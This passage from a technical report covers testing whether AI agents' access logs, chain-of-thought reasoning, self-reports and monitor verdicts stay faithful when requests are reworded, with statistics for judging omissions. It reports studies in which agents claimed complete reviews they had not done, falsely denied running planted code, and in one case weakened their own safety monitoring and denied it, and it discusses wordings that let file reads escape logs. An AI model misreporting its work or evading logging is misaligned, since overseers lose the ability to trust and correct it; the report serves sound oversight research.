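For example, suppose the log also loses 5% of entries under every wording. The tester could run each version ten times and decide that the gap is present if at least three runs have an omission. This rule would miss an omission rate of 60% about 1.2% of the time, and would mistake a rate of 5% for the gap about equally often. Over 20 tests (200 runs), the chance of at least one wrong decision is about one in five. The pseudocode therefore tests both final wordings 20 more times. The search picked these requests for their unusual results,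 so only new runs can fairly estimate their omission rates.

Runs in which the assistant did not open the file can't show an omission, so they need to be treated separately. Otherwise, an edit that stops the assistant from reading the contract would appear to fix the gap. Zeller and Hildebrandt allowed a test to be "unresolved" as well as passed or failed. A version of the request can also be marked unresolved if its independent record shows too few accesses to judge, or if it is an intermediate wording that no longer makes sense.

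The final report has to keep both wordings. Ba and colleagues found that many database bug reports contained only one shortened input, without the second input or the relation that had exposed the bug. They had to reconstruct the pairs by hand, which was impossible for some bugs. Lehmann and Pradel tried to give developers a short program that triggered the bug and a very similar one that did not. They produced these by hand and said they would like to automate this step.

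### Grouping findings by cause

A search can find the same fault hundreds of times. In the ToolFuzz comparison, 999 failing requests produced only 41 different errors. Qian and colleagues grouped crashes by the first line of the crash report, which shows where the program crashed. A missing access record leaves no such line, so a tester has to group gaps by other features, such as the edit that remains after reduction, the missing fields, and the logging code that ran for only one wording.

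These groups are provisional because different edits can expose the same fault. A table and a bulleted list, for example, may both cause omissions because neither has references for the harness to copy. A single edit can also expose several faults, such as when asking for a table reveals one fault for long files and another for short ones. The most reliable check is to repair one suspected cause and rerun all the findings. Those that disappear probably shared that cause. Ba and colleagues similarly note that testers can count distinct wrong-output bugs only after developers have fixed them.

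### What remains untested

The evidence for the parts of this search method comes mostly from databases, compilers and other software that gives the same output each time. ToolFuzz is the exception, but it looked for faulty tools and wrong answers, not faulty logs. Nobody seems to have measured whether partial signals lead to omissions, whether Metamorphic Coverage is still informative when an agent's path varies by chance, or how often repeated delta debugging finds the right edit in a sentence. Dividing the 6,000 runs into 1,200, 3,600 and 1,200 is a reasonable starting point, but it isn't based on an experiment.

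A maker could test the whole search by planting faults in a copy of the harness. Some faults should affect every table, for example, and others only rare combinations of features. The maker would give random and guided searches 6,000 runs each and count the planted faults each found. If the guided search found no more than the random one, the guidance would not be worth building. Planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, so the comparison would be more informative than either total.

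### Handling the findings

A successful search produces requests that make an agent open a file without recording it. Anyone who wanted to read the salary list unnoticed could use them. Reduction makes the problem worse, because the short wording that helps a developer find the cause is also the easiest to misuse.

*ChainFuzzer* (2026) shows that automated searches can produce such material in large amounts. It looks for requests that lead an agent through its tools to a harmful operation. It found 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 popular agents tested, at a rate of about three per million tokens (the pieces of text that models process). Each result includes the request, the agent's tool calls and evidence of the effect, so a developer can reproduce the vulnerability, as could an attacker who obtained the results.

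The tester can limit this risk by running the search on invented files under test accounts and sharing the exact wordings only with the people who repair the logging. Others can work with a reference number, the affected versions and a general description of the cause. The findings should also be stored away from the agent under test, because its log may not show who has read them.

An operator who finds a fault in a harness made by another company should report it privately to the maker. A useful report contains both wordings, the number of runs and omissions for each, the relevant part of the independent record, and the versions of the model and harness. They can agree on a publication date that leaves time for a repair. Customers still need to know about the fault because their old logs may be incomplete. The maker can tell them which dates and record types the fault affected without publishing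 the wordings.

After a repair, the reduced pairs become regression tests, which check that an old fault has not returned. Two of the four gaps that Datadog found in Copilot Studio reappeared within weeks of their repair, so the maker should run the pairs again whenever the harness or model changes, together with new wordings of the same kind. A repair that only blocks the reported wording would pass the old tests but probably fail some of the new ones.

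Five pairs with ten runs per wording take only 100 runs, but the collection will grow. *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing* (Srinivasan and Kanewala, 2021) describes a way to decide which relations to run first. The tester starts with the relation that exposed the most faults in the previous version, removes those faults from the list, and then chooses the relation that exposed the most of those left. Suppose changing the form of the answer exposed five logging faults, translation exposed four of the same five, and splitting a request exposed a sixth. The tester would run the form and splitting relations before translation, because together they exposed all six faults.

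In experiments on three open-source programs with artificial faults, this ordering reduced the number of relations worth running from eight to four for some programs and cut the average time to detect a fault by up to 68% compared with a random order. The method relies on past faults, so makers should reserve some runs for relations that have not yet exposed a fault.

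## Do the same tests work on reasoning text, self-reports and alerts?

People who oversee agents also use signals other than access records. They may read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, or the report an agent gives at the end of a task. They may also wait for alerts from a monitor, often another language model that reads what the agent did. Wording can distort any of these signals, so a tester can write a metamorphic relation for each. The difficulty is finding a substitute for A(x), the accesses that took place.

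| Signal | Relation | What takes the place of A(x) | How the tester knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| access record | same accesses, same entries | the accesses themselves | from an independent record or markers |
| reasoning text | if a hint changes the answer, the reasoning mentions the hint | the cause of the answer | by inference from runs with and without the hint |
| self-report | the agent's account matches what it did, however the question is put | the actions in the finished run | from an independent record |
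| alert | same actions, same verdict | the actions in the text that the monitor reads | by keeping them fixed |

### The paired-prompt test

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this text reveals what influenced the answer, researchers ask a question twice and add a hint the second time. Suppose a model answers A to a multiple-choice question, but switches to C when the question also mentions that a professor favours C. Its reasoning should then mention the professor. If a(x) is the answer to question x, T(x) the reasoning, and x + h the question with hint h added, the relation is

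if a(x + h) ≠ a(x) and a(x + h) is the answer that h suggests, then T(x + h) mentions h.

Like the control request that needed an extra file, the follow-up makes a real difference, and the record should show it.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they biased models with cues such as an answer attributed to an expert, and the models' explanations did not mention the cues. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint on questions from MMLU and GPQA, two standard exam-style question sets. By Young's account, when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate completeness.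 When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. One hint only reordered the options. The other five added text and led models to switch to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases. Young used two methods to decide whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged every case. In the second, a keyword search looked for words such as "professor", and three other models voted on the cases without a match.

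| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and vote |
|---|---|---|
| the model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| an expert's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| an answer in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| the answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| an answer obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| all five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

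The methods' results differ most for the expert's opinion, which has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. A keyword search counts any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the answer depended on the hint, a kind of judgement that comparing file names doesn't require.

Claude Sonnet 4 judged that individual models acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size explained almost none of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, the criterion for acknowledging them was broader, and the model may have changed. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

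People who see only the final answer miss most of the acknowledgements of the hint. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### Inferring what caused an answer

Young ran each version of a question once and treated every switch to the suggested answer as an effect of the hint. But if a model switches by chance, its reasoning can be accurate without mentioning the hint, and the test still counts the omission as a failure.

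OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) uses repeated runs and asks whether a monitor that reads the reasoning can detect the hint's influence. Let p₀ be the share of runs that give the suggested answer without the hint, and p₁ the share with it. If p₁ is larger, the hint caused at least a fraction

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the suggested answers in the runs with the hint. If the monitor flags a share D of those answers, OpenAI's measure of detection is D/R, with a maximum of 1.

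For example, suppose a model gives the suggested answer in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and in 80 of 100 with it. R is then 0.75, so the hint caused at least 60 of the 80 answers, but nobody can tell which 60. If the monitor flags 48 of the 80, D is 0.6 and OpenAI's measure is 0.8. That is the true detection rate only if all 48 flags fall on answers the hint caused. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, prove that the measure is an upper bound and derive a lower one:

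max(0, (D + R − 1) / R).

In the example, the lower bound is about 0.47, which applies if 20 of the flags fall on answers the model would have given anyway, leaving 28 of the 60. More runs do not close the gap between 0.47 and 0.8. The bounds meet only if the model never gives the suggested answer without the hint.

The gap can change a study's conclusion. Fu, Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to describe the role of hints in its reasoning. On one set of logic problems, the score rose by 12.45 points when based on the upper bound but fell by 6.22 when based on the lower bound, so the results don't show whether the training helped on those problems.

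Chance also affects which hints a study includes. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, explain that about half of hints with no effect will seem to have a positive one because estimates from 30 runs per version are noisy. OpenAI's original method kept these cases, so one test seemed to show a model's reasoning becoming less informative late in training, when in fact the prompts had mostly stopped affecting its answers. OpenAI now uses 60% of the runs to decide whether a hint works and the other 40% to measure detection.

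A failed test of reasoning text is therefore weaker evidence than a missing access record. If the file server delivered the contract and the log doesn't list it, a single run proves the omission. With reasoning text, a tester can show that a hint influenced a certain share of the answers, but usually can't prove that a particular text left out the cause of its answer.

Some tests don't use planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) compares a model's reasoning on logically contradictory questions. If a model answers yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and also answers yes to the reverse, at least one line of reasoning is wrong, even if each looks sound alone. This method is closer to ordinary use, but it gives even less information about the real cause of an answer.

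### Incomplete reasoning can still be useful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A chain of thought condenses a large computation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out. They sampled 128 responses per question from three small models and calculated the probability that at least one of several reasoning texts would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the probability with 16 texts was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for the other two models. When the hint was in metadata or visual marks, extra samples made little difference.

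They also replaced reasoning that did not mention the hint with three dots. In many of their settings, this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, so the reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it left out the hint. This is a good argument against dismissing such reasoning as made up afterwards. The result is less reassuring for overseers, because they normally have one reasoning text per run and can't sample 15 more to check whether any mention the hint.

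METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, offers a stronger defence in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). Its premise is that a model planning something complicated, such as sabotage, probably has to write some of the plan down. METR gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten earlier attempts, together with one of 131 clues to the answer. The answers were whole numbers, which made guessing impractical, so p₀ was close to zero and a correct answer almost certainly meant that the model had used the clue.

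Some clues were too complex for a model to use without written reasoning. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which a model may have neither shown its steps nor mentioned the clue. METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and decide whether the model had used one. It recognised 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and judged that 96.2% of the others had not. Even for the simplest clues, which models often failed to acknowledge, it recognised an average of 99% of the runs that used them.

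Reasoning can therefore reveal an influence without mentioning it. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication. The reasoning is incomplete, but a monitor that can fill in the result can still follow it.

METR's experiment used an unnatural prompt to make models rely on the clues, which may also have made them mention the clues more often. False alarms would be a problem in practice too. If 100 of 100,000 runs used a forbidden clue, a monitor with METR's detection and false-alarm rates would catch about 99 of them, but would flag about 3,800 runs that hadn't used one. The monitor would be useful for choosing which runs to inspect, but not for deciding which runs had used a forbidden clue.

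Newer models' reasoning may also be less revealing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. This evidence comes largely from tests that told the model to avoid detection, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall. Even so, METR's rates may not hold for Astra, because they come from models released by mid-2025.

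### Asking an agent what it did

Self-reports are easier to test because the run is over before the tester asks about it. Let S_q be the accesses that the agent claims when the question has wording q, and I the accesses in an independent record of the run. The relation is

S_q = I for every wording q.

The tester can save the agent's state at the end of a run and ask each copy a different question. All the copies share the same accesses, so a difference between their reports can't come from what the agent did.

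*The Agent Knew* (2026) uses this design. It takes an agent's state after its last action and generates the final report under several requests. One is neutral, one reminds the agent to check the report against its actions, and one tells it not to claim anything the record doesn't support. Another supplies a log of the agent's actions, so it changes the evidence as well as the wording. The reminder to check increased the number of lies. Testers should include requests that seem likely to make a report more accurate, because they may make it less accurate.

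Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) made the most extensive measurements, in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents based on 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review every file in a collection and report how they had done it. The five tasks included a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. The researchers counted a file as read if the model received at least one line that appeared in no other file, which served much like a marker. Another model compared each agent's report with the list of files the agent had read.

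The agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report was misleading because it claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. This rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The defects that Smyth and colleagues planted in the files show how much the misleading reports mattered.

| Outcome | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
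| agent read part of every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| agent skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |
| agent skipped files and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| agent skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |

The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their users at least knew that the review was incomplete.

Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler sets of tasks did not reliably produce false reports, so their rates of false reports don't apply to everyday work. They relied on transcripts, including the records each harness saved of work by additional agents. If a harness failed to save a read, an honest report would look false. They did not vary the wording of the question about the review, so a tester would need to combine their measurements with the design of *The Agent Knew* to find gaps that depend on the instructions.

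Logs from outside the agent have also exposed false reports. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents on projects where a planted file took the place of a program component with the same name. The agent ran the planted code in 62 trials. It showed awareness of the risk at some point in 46 of them, but mentioned the security problem in its final report in only 13. Some of those reports falsely denied that the code had run. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring and then falsely denied it.

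A report can also mislead when every action in it is real. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested part of a plugin with a simulated client. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt. Comparing S_q with I would show no mismatch because the agent did run the test, so a tester also has to check whether the actions support the conclusions.

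Asking an agent about its habits is a poor substitute for asking about a particular run. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models chose explicit admission as their usual way of dealing with mistakes in 96.4% of answers, but the observed rate was 22.9%. The form of the question also matters, although neither form tested in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) was very useful. The correlation between models' descriptions of themselves and their behaviour was 0.04 when they were asked directly and 0.22 when they had to choose between two situations.

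### Giving a monitor the same actions in different words

A monitor's verdict should depend on what the agent did. Let r and r′ be two descriptions of a run that contain the same actions and differ only in the surrounding wording. If V is the monitor's verdict, the relation is

V(r) = V(r′).

The tester can take one stored run, reword the text around the actions and give both versions to the monitor. The agent doesn't run again, so the actions are exactly the same in both. But the rewording must not change what the user authorised. Opening the salary list is suspicious if the employee asked for a summary of the supplier contract, but normal if the employee asked for the highest salary.

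No published study appears to have tested monitors of agents' actions in this way. The nearest evidence concerns model judges, which are language models that grade or compare other models' answers. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) gave two judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, the same 80 pairs of answers ten times each. Between about 3% and 8% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge and the order of the answers. If rewording changed 10% of a monitor's verdicts, much of that could be chance. The average also hides large differences between cases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's rate of changed verdicts was 0% on some questions and 46% on others.

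*JudgeSense* (2026) accounts for this variation by comparing judges' agreement across wordings with their agreement on identical repeats. It tested 25 judges on 880 items. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the task that asked for a rating on a scale and by at most 0.057 on the others. Monitors that rate how suspicious a run is and raise an alert above some threshold may have the same weakness, so testers should compare the ratings as well as the alerts.

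Adding even harmless text to a run could affect the verdict. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) therefore uses a neutral note as a control. Compared with this note, irrelevant cues multiplied the odds of a changed verdict by 2.3 to 18.3, depending on the cue. If the neutral note changed 5% of verdicts, the cues would change about 11% to 49%.

A monitor that never raises an alert would pass any test that only checks for matching verdicts, so the tests also need pairs that should receive different verdicts. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) includes both kinds. Some of its changes, such as altering the layout or paraphrasing an answer, should leave the score unchanged. It also makes changes that should reverse the judge's decision. The tester could do the same for a monitor of the document assistant by adding an unauthorised read of the salary list to an otherwise harmless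 run.

Using several monitors may help if they make different mistakes. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded the policy given to four safety judges without changing its meaning. In every pair of judges, both changed their verdicts on fewer than 20% of the items where at least one did. A majority vote would therefore probably be more stable than a single judge.

More monitors won't help if they all read the same incomplete log. If the harness omits the salary list, they may all find nothing suspicious, whatever the wording. To check for this, a tester can give a monitor the harness's log and, separately, an independent record of the same run in the same format. If only the independent record causes an alert, repeating both tests will show whether the log or chance caused the difference.

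## What does a failed test prove, and what does a passed one?

A failed test can support two claims. The first is that the log omitted an access, which a single run can prove if a reliable independent record shows the access. The second is that omissions are more frequent with one wording than with another, which requires many runs and a statistical test. A passed test is weaker evidence because it covers only the requests that the tester tried.

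### Two wordings, 40 runs each

A tester asks the document assistant for the supplier contract's payment dates in two wordings, 40 times each, in random order. An independent record shows whether the assistant read the contract in each run.

| | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the assistant read the contract | 38 | 30 |
| Reads that the log lists | 38 | 24 |
| Reads missing from the log | 0 | 6 |
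| Runs without a log entry for the contract | 2 | 16 |

Each of the six missing entries proves that the logging is faulty, however rare the fault and whatever its cause, once the tester has ruled out a few other explanations. The log may not have updated yet (Datadog's researchers waited a day for theirs), the read may belong to another run, or the two records may define an access differently.

A tester who has only the logs would compare the numbers in the bottom row, 2 and 16. But in ten of those 16 runs the assistant never opened the contract, so only six are omissions. Fisher's exact test, the usual statistical test for such small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.0003 on the bottom row. This is strong evidence that the log lists the contract less often under the second wording, but a perfect log could also list it less often if the assistant read the contract less often.

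To find out whether the wording affects the logging, the tester should compare 0 omissions in 38 reads with 6 in 30. If the wording made no difference, the six omissions would be scattered at random among the 68 reads. The probability that all six would fall among the 30 reads under the second wording is

(30/68) × (29/67) × (28/66) × (27/65) × (26/64) × (25/63) ≈ 0.005.

This is the p-value. A two-sided test, which also counts equally unlikely results in the other direction, gives the same number here. The p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a lopsided result, not that there is a 0.5% probability that the wording has no effect. The size of the effect is uncertain. The log omitted 20% of the reads under the second wording, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 39%.

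The calculation assumes that the omissions are independent. If all six happened in the same ten minutes, while the log's storage was full, they are one event and the p-value is much too small. The wording may also affect the logging indirectly. It might make the assistant open the budget as well, and the harness might lose entries when two reads come close together. The log would still have an instruction-dependent gap, but the developer should look for the fault in how the harness handles simultaneous reads. Comparing only runs in which the assistant opened the same set of files, as the conditional relation requires, would separate this indirect effect from a direct one if enough such runs remain.

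This procedure is a form of statistical metamorphic testing, which Guderlei and Mayer introduced in 2007. It tests the hypothesis that the omission rate per read is the same for both wordings. Guderlei, Mayer and colleagues note in a companion paper, *Testing Randomized Software by Means of Statistical Hypothesis Tests*, that research on testing had mostly dealt with programs that do not behave randomly.

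*Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems* applies the method to image-recognition networks, whose training starts from random values. With this method, testers don't have to fix those values to make the runs repeatable. This matters for agents too, because customers who use a model over the internet usually can't make it repeat a run exactly. *A Hitchhiker's guide to statistical tests for assessing randomized algorithms* reviewed publications from 2009 and 2010 and found that software engineering studies of randomised algorithms tended not to account properly for chance.

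### Six hundred comparisons

A p-value of 0.005 is convincing if the tester chose the two wordings in advance, but much less so if the pair stood out among hundreds. The search described earlier produced 600 pairs by combining 50 tasks with 12 transformations. Suppose the tester compares the omission rate for each pair with that of a separate set of runs on the original request, and reports every p-value below 0.05. Even if wording never affects the log, about 600 × 0.05 = 30 comparisons will fall below the threshold by chance. The number may be lower in practice because Fisher's test is conservative when omissions are rare.

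The independent record shows that the omissions behind these 30 findings are real, but the conclusion that a particular wording causes them is false. If wording does cause omissions in three other pairs and the test detects all three, the tester will have about 33 findings and no way to tell which three are right. A developer could spend weeks looking for a connection between tables and missing entries when the log loses entries at random.

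The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.05/600, or about 0.00008. This limits the probability of even one false finding to at most 5%, but it makes real gaps harder to detect. With 38 and 30 reads, the second wording would have needed 11 omissions to meet this threshold, instead of six.

An approach that needs fewer runs is to use the 600 comparisons only to choose candidates, and then test the 33 candidates with new runs. The threshold for the second round is 0.05/33, or about 0.0015. The 20 new runs per wording suggested earlier are enough to confirm an omission rate of 60%, but not one of 20%. Four omissions in 20 reads against none in 20 give a p-value of 0.11. With 50 reads per wording, ten omissions against none give a p-value of about 0.001.

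As a check on the statistics, one of the 12 transformations leaves the request unchanged, so 50 of the 600 comparisons are between two sets of runs on identical text. Two or three of these may have p-values below 0.05 by chance. If 15 do, something other than wording is affecting the results, such as a software update halfway through the test, and the tester should not trust the other 550 comparisons either.

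### Failures caused by the relation

For a tester without an independent record, a violation may also mean that the relation does not fit the requests. Duque-Torres and colleagues developed a method for sorting violations into faults and misfits. It runs a program on random inputs, records whether each one satisfies the relation, and searches for rules that connect features of the input to violations. When they tried it on the calculator mentioned earlier, one relation required the result to stay the same when the same constant was added to both numbers. This is right for subtraction, but it failed for every addition, so they concluded that the relation does not apply to addition. Once a tester has looked for obvious faults, the method assumes that any relation that always fails is a misfit.

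That assumption would be dangerous for access logs. If the assistant's harness never writes an entry when the answer is a table, a relation that compares a request for a sentence with a request for a table will fail every time, and the tester would discard it as unsuitable. The search for rules might still show that violations occur only when the request asks for a table. Someone would then have to find out whether asking for a table changed what the assistant read or what the harness recorded.

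### What 300 recorded reads show

If a test finds no omissions, the omission rate may still be above zero. Suppose the independent record shows 300 reads and the log lists all of them. If the true omission rate were 1%, the probability of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher rate would make it less likely. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

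Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for a small rate p, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. One omission in the 300 reads would raise the limit to about 1.6% and prove that the log has a fault.

Even with a limit of 1%, an assistant that reads 100,000 files a month could leave up to 1,000 reads out of its log. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires 3,000 test reads with no omissions.

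Runs in which the assistant opened nothing don't count as trials, because the log had nothing to omit. Several reads in one run may not be independent trials. If a fault makes the harness lose the entire record of a run, 30 runs with ten reads each give only 30 chances to find it, and the limit is 10%, not the 1% that would apply to 300 independent reads.

The limit also applies to the average omission rate across the requests in the test. If the 300 reads came from 30 wordings with ten reads each, the average is below 1%, but any one of those wordings could have an omission rate as high as 26%. At that rate, ten reads would have a 5% chance of producing no omissions.

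The rule does not cover wordings outside the sample unless the sample is random, just as an opinion poll is informative about a country only if its respondents are randomly selected. Requests that a tester makes up or a search program generates are not a random selection of what employees will type. For Copilot's log in June 2025, a limit of 1% based on 300 ordinary requests for summaries would not have applied to the phrasing that left the file out.

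A company could get a more useful limit on the fault rate by replaying a random sample of last month's real requests in a test deployment. The result would apply to that month's mix of requests until the maker changes the model or the harness. But if one request in 10,000 triggers a fault, a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one. An employee who wants to read the salary list unnoticed can keep using wording that triggers the fault, so the average rate doesn't limit deliberate misuse.

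### Measuring what a test suite can detect

Passing tests, however many there are, don't cover untried wordings, so a tester needs another way to measure how thorough a set of tests is. Fu and colleagues, writing about metamorphic testing in general, argue that a complete list of the properties a program should have is impossible to obtain. They propose a relative measure instead, under which every source input should take part in at least k relations that set different requirements for the outputs. In experiments on seven programs, test suites with higher scores usually detected more faults.

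For the document assistant, this measure would count a change of layout and a translation as the same kind of relation, because both require the two records to be equal. It would count splitting a request in two as another kind, because that requires the records to add up. The measure may undervalue some useful tests, since a layout change and a translation can expose different faults in a harness.

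Planted faults, like those Liu and colleagues used to compare relations with an oracle, give a more direct measure. The maker puts one deliberate fault in each of several copies of the logging code, then runs the whole test suite on every copy. The share of copies that fail shows how well the suite detects faults of those kinds.

| Planted fault | Comparing the logs for two wordings | Comparing each log with an independent record |
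|---|---|---|
| no entry when the answer is a table | detects it if only one request asks for a table | detects it if a request asks for a table |
| no entry for the salary list | misses it if both requests use that file | detects it if a request uses that file |
| one entry in 20 lost at random | may detect differences, but they do not depend on the wording | detects it, given enough reads |
| no entry when the request is longer than 500 words | detects it if only one request is that long | detects it if a request is that long |
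| an extra entry left over from the previous request | detects it if the previous requests used different files | detects it if the previous request used another file |

A suite that detects 18 of 20 planted faults has a 90% detection rate for those faults, but its rate for real faults may be much lower, because people plant the faults they can imagine and testers can imagine the same ones. Someone other than the tester should therefore choose the planted faults, preferably based on real cases such as Copilot's missing files or the replies that SWE-agent refused and did not save. The two undetected faults may be more informative than the 18 detected ones. For example, if the suite misses a fault that occurs with long requests, it needs longer requests.

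Planting faults also tests the software that makes the comparisons. A suite with 300 reads should detect a fault that loses 2% of entries more than 99% of the time. If the suite detects a planted fault of that size in only half of its runs, the comparison software may be discarding log lines it can't interpret, and the suite's earlier passes are weak evidence that the logs are complete.

Customers can't change the harness of a cloud assistant, but they can delete entries from a copy of its log and check that their comparison reports the deletions. This shows whether the comparison works, but not whether the requests would trigger a real fault. Zhao suggests a similar trial for auditors, which nobody has yet run. The experimenters would take complete records that contain known violations, then delete fields, entries or the whole independent record and sign the shortened log again. They would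 count the auditors' correct verdicts and false accusations, and how often the auditors recognised that the evidence was insufficient.

### Contradicted, supported or undecidable

A company may want to claim that its log lists every file the assistant opened in March. According to Zhao's argument from two histories, the log alone can't support this claim, because it would look the same if the assistant had opened another file and the harness had failed to record it.

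Zhao requires a company to fix the policy, the period, the records and the decision rule in advance, and the claim also lacks most of these. The company must also say who writes each record, and the auditor must be able to obtain the records. An auditable version might state that every read of a company file by the assistant in March left an entry naming the file and the employee, and that the auditor will check this against the file server's log, which the IT department keeps. Zhao borrows the approach from financial auditing, where auditors check separately that recorded events happened (occurrence) and that all events were recorded (completeness). For an agent's log, the first check finds fabrications and the second finds omissions.

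An auditor can reach one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one action broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action and that each action complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor should name the record that would have settled it.

A single exception contradicts a claim, but supporting the claim requires evidence about every action. In the example with 40 runs per wording, the first missing entry contradicts the claim that the log is complete, regardless of the 62 correct entries. The table gives verdicts for other test results. In each case, the claim is that the log lists every file the assistant opened during the test.

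| Test result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| an independent record shows a read by the assistant that is missing from the full log | contradicted |
| an answer contains the contract's new marker, the log has no entry for the contract, and the marker had no other route to the answer | contradicted |
| the logs for two wordings differ, and there is no independent record | undecidable |
| all the logs match one another, and there is no independent record | undecidable |
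| every log matches the file server's record, but the assistant can also get text from a search index | undecidable |
| every log matches a reliable record that no access can bypass | supported |

The last verdict applies only to the runs in the test. No test could support the claim that the log will be complete for every wording, because most of the runs the claim covers have not happened. The claim that one wording causes more omissions than another doesn't fit the three verdicts either. Zhao leaves sampling aside, so a tester has to report the p-value and confidence interval instead of a verdict.

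Some apparent contradictions can't be settled with the available records. In an example Zhao invented for teaching, a signed log lists three emails from an agent, but the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its log doesn't cover, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Judging that email requires another record that identifies the sender. The same problem arises when a file server logs every read under one shared account, because a read missing from the assistant's log is an omission only if the assistant made it.

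Lost records also limit what an auditor can conclude. In another part of the example, a storage migration destroyed an hour of the log that should show whether a person approved an email. The auditor can't report a violation, because the approval may have been in the lost hour. The loss of the log is a separate finding. If a tester loses an hour of the assistant's log, the tester can't reach a verdict on any reads during that hour either.

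The idea of an undecidable verdict comes from Nian and colleagues, who proved a related result about log formats. If a policy depends on a field that is missing from every relevant entry, the log can't show whether anyone followed the policy, however many events it contains. For example, employees might need a manager's approval to see the salary list. A log that records file names but not approvals can pass thousands of tests that compare file names and still be useless for checking this rule.

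### If the independent record is wrong

Zhao's proofs assume that the independent writer accurately records everything that passes through it. This is reasonable for a mathematical model, but real file servers and proxies have faults, as did the debuggers used to check profilers.

Errors in the independent record can make the verdict wrong in either direction. One exception is enough to contradict a claim, so a single false entry can make an accurate log fail the test. Suppose a virus scanner sometimes opens files under the assistant's account, and the server logs these as the assistant's reads. If this affects one entry in 10,000, then in a month with 100,000 reads the assistant's log will wrongly appear to omit about ten. If the server and the harness instead lose the same entries when the system is busy, the two records will match and the log will seem complete.

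The tester can check the independent record separately by having a script, with no agent involved, open 1,000 test files at known times. Each read should appear in the server's log exactly once, and no reads should appear under the assistant's account while it is idle. If all 1,000 reads appear, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the server's omission rate under those conditions, so the check should run under the same load as the main test.

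A tester with two imperfect records can also estimate how many accesses are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Suppose 86 accesses appear in both records, nine only in the server's and four only in the assistant's. If the records lose entries independently of each other and contain no false ones, the estimated number missing from both is 9 × 4 / 86, or about 0.4. But the two records may well omit the same kinds of access. Text from a search index, for instance, might appear in neither, and the estimate would then be far too low.

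Before reporting an important contradiction, the tester should therefore look for a second piece of evidence. If the server shows a read of the contract and the contract's marker also appears in the traffic to the model, the read almost certainly happened.

### What the law and the standards require

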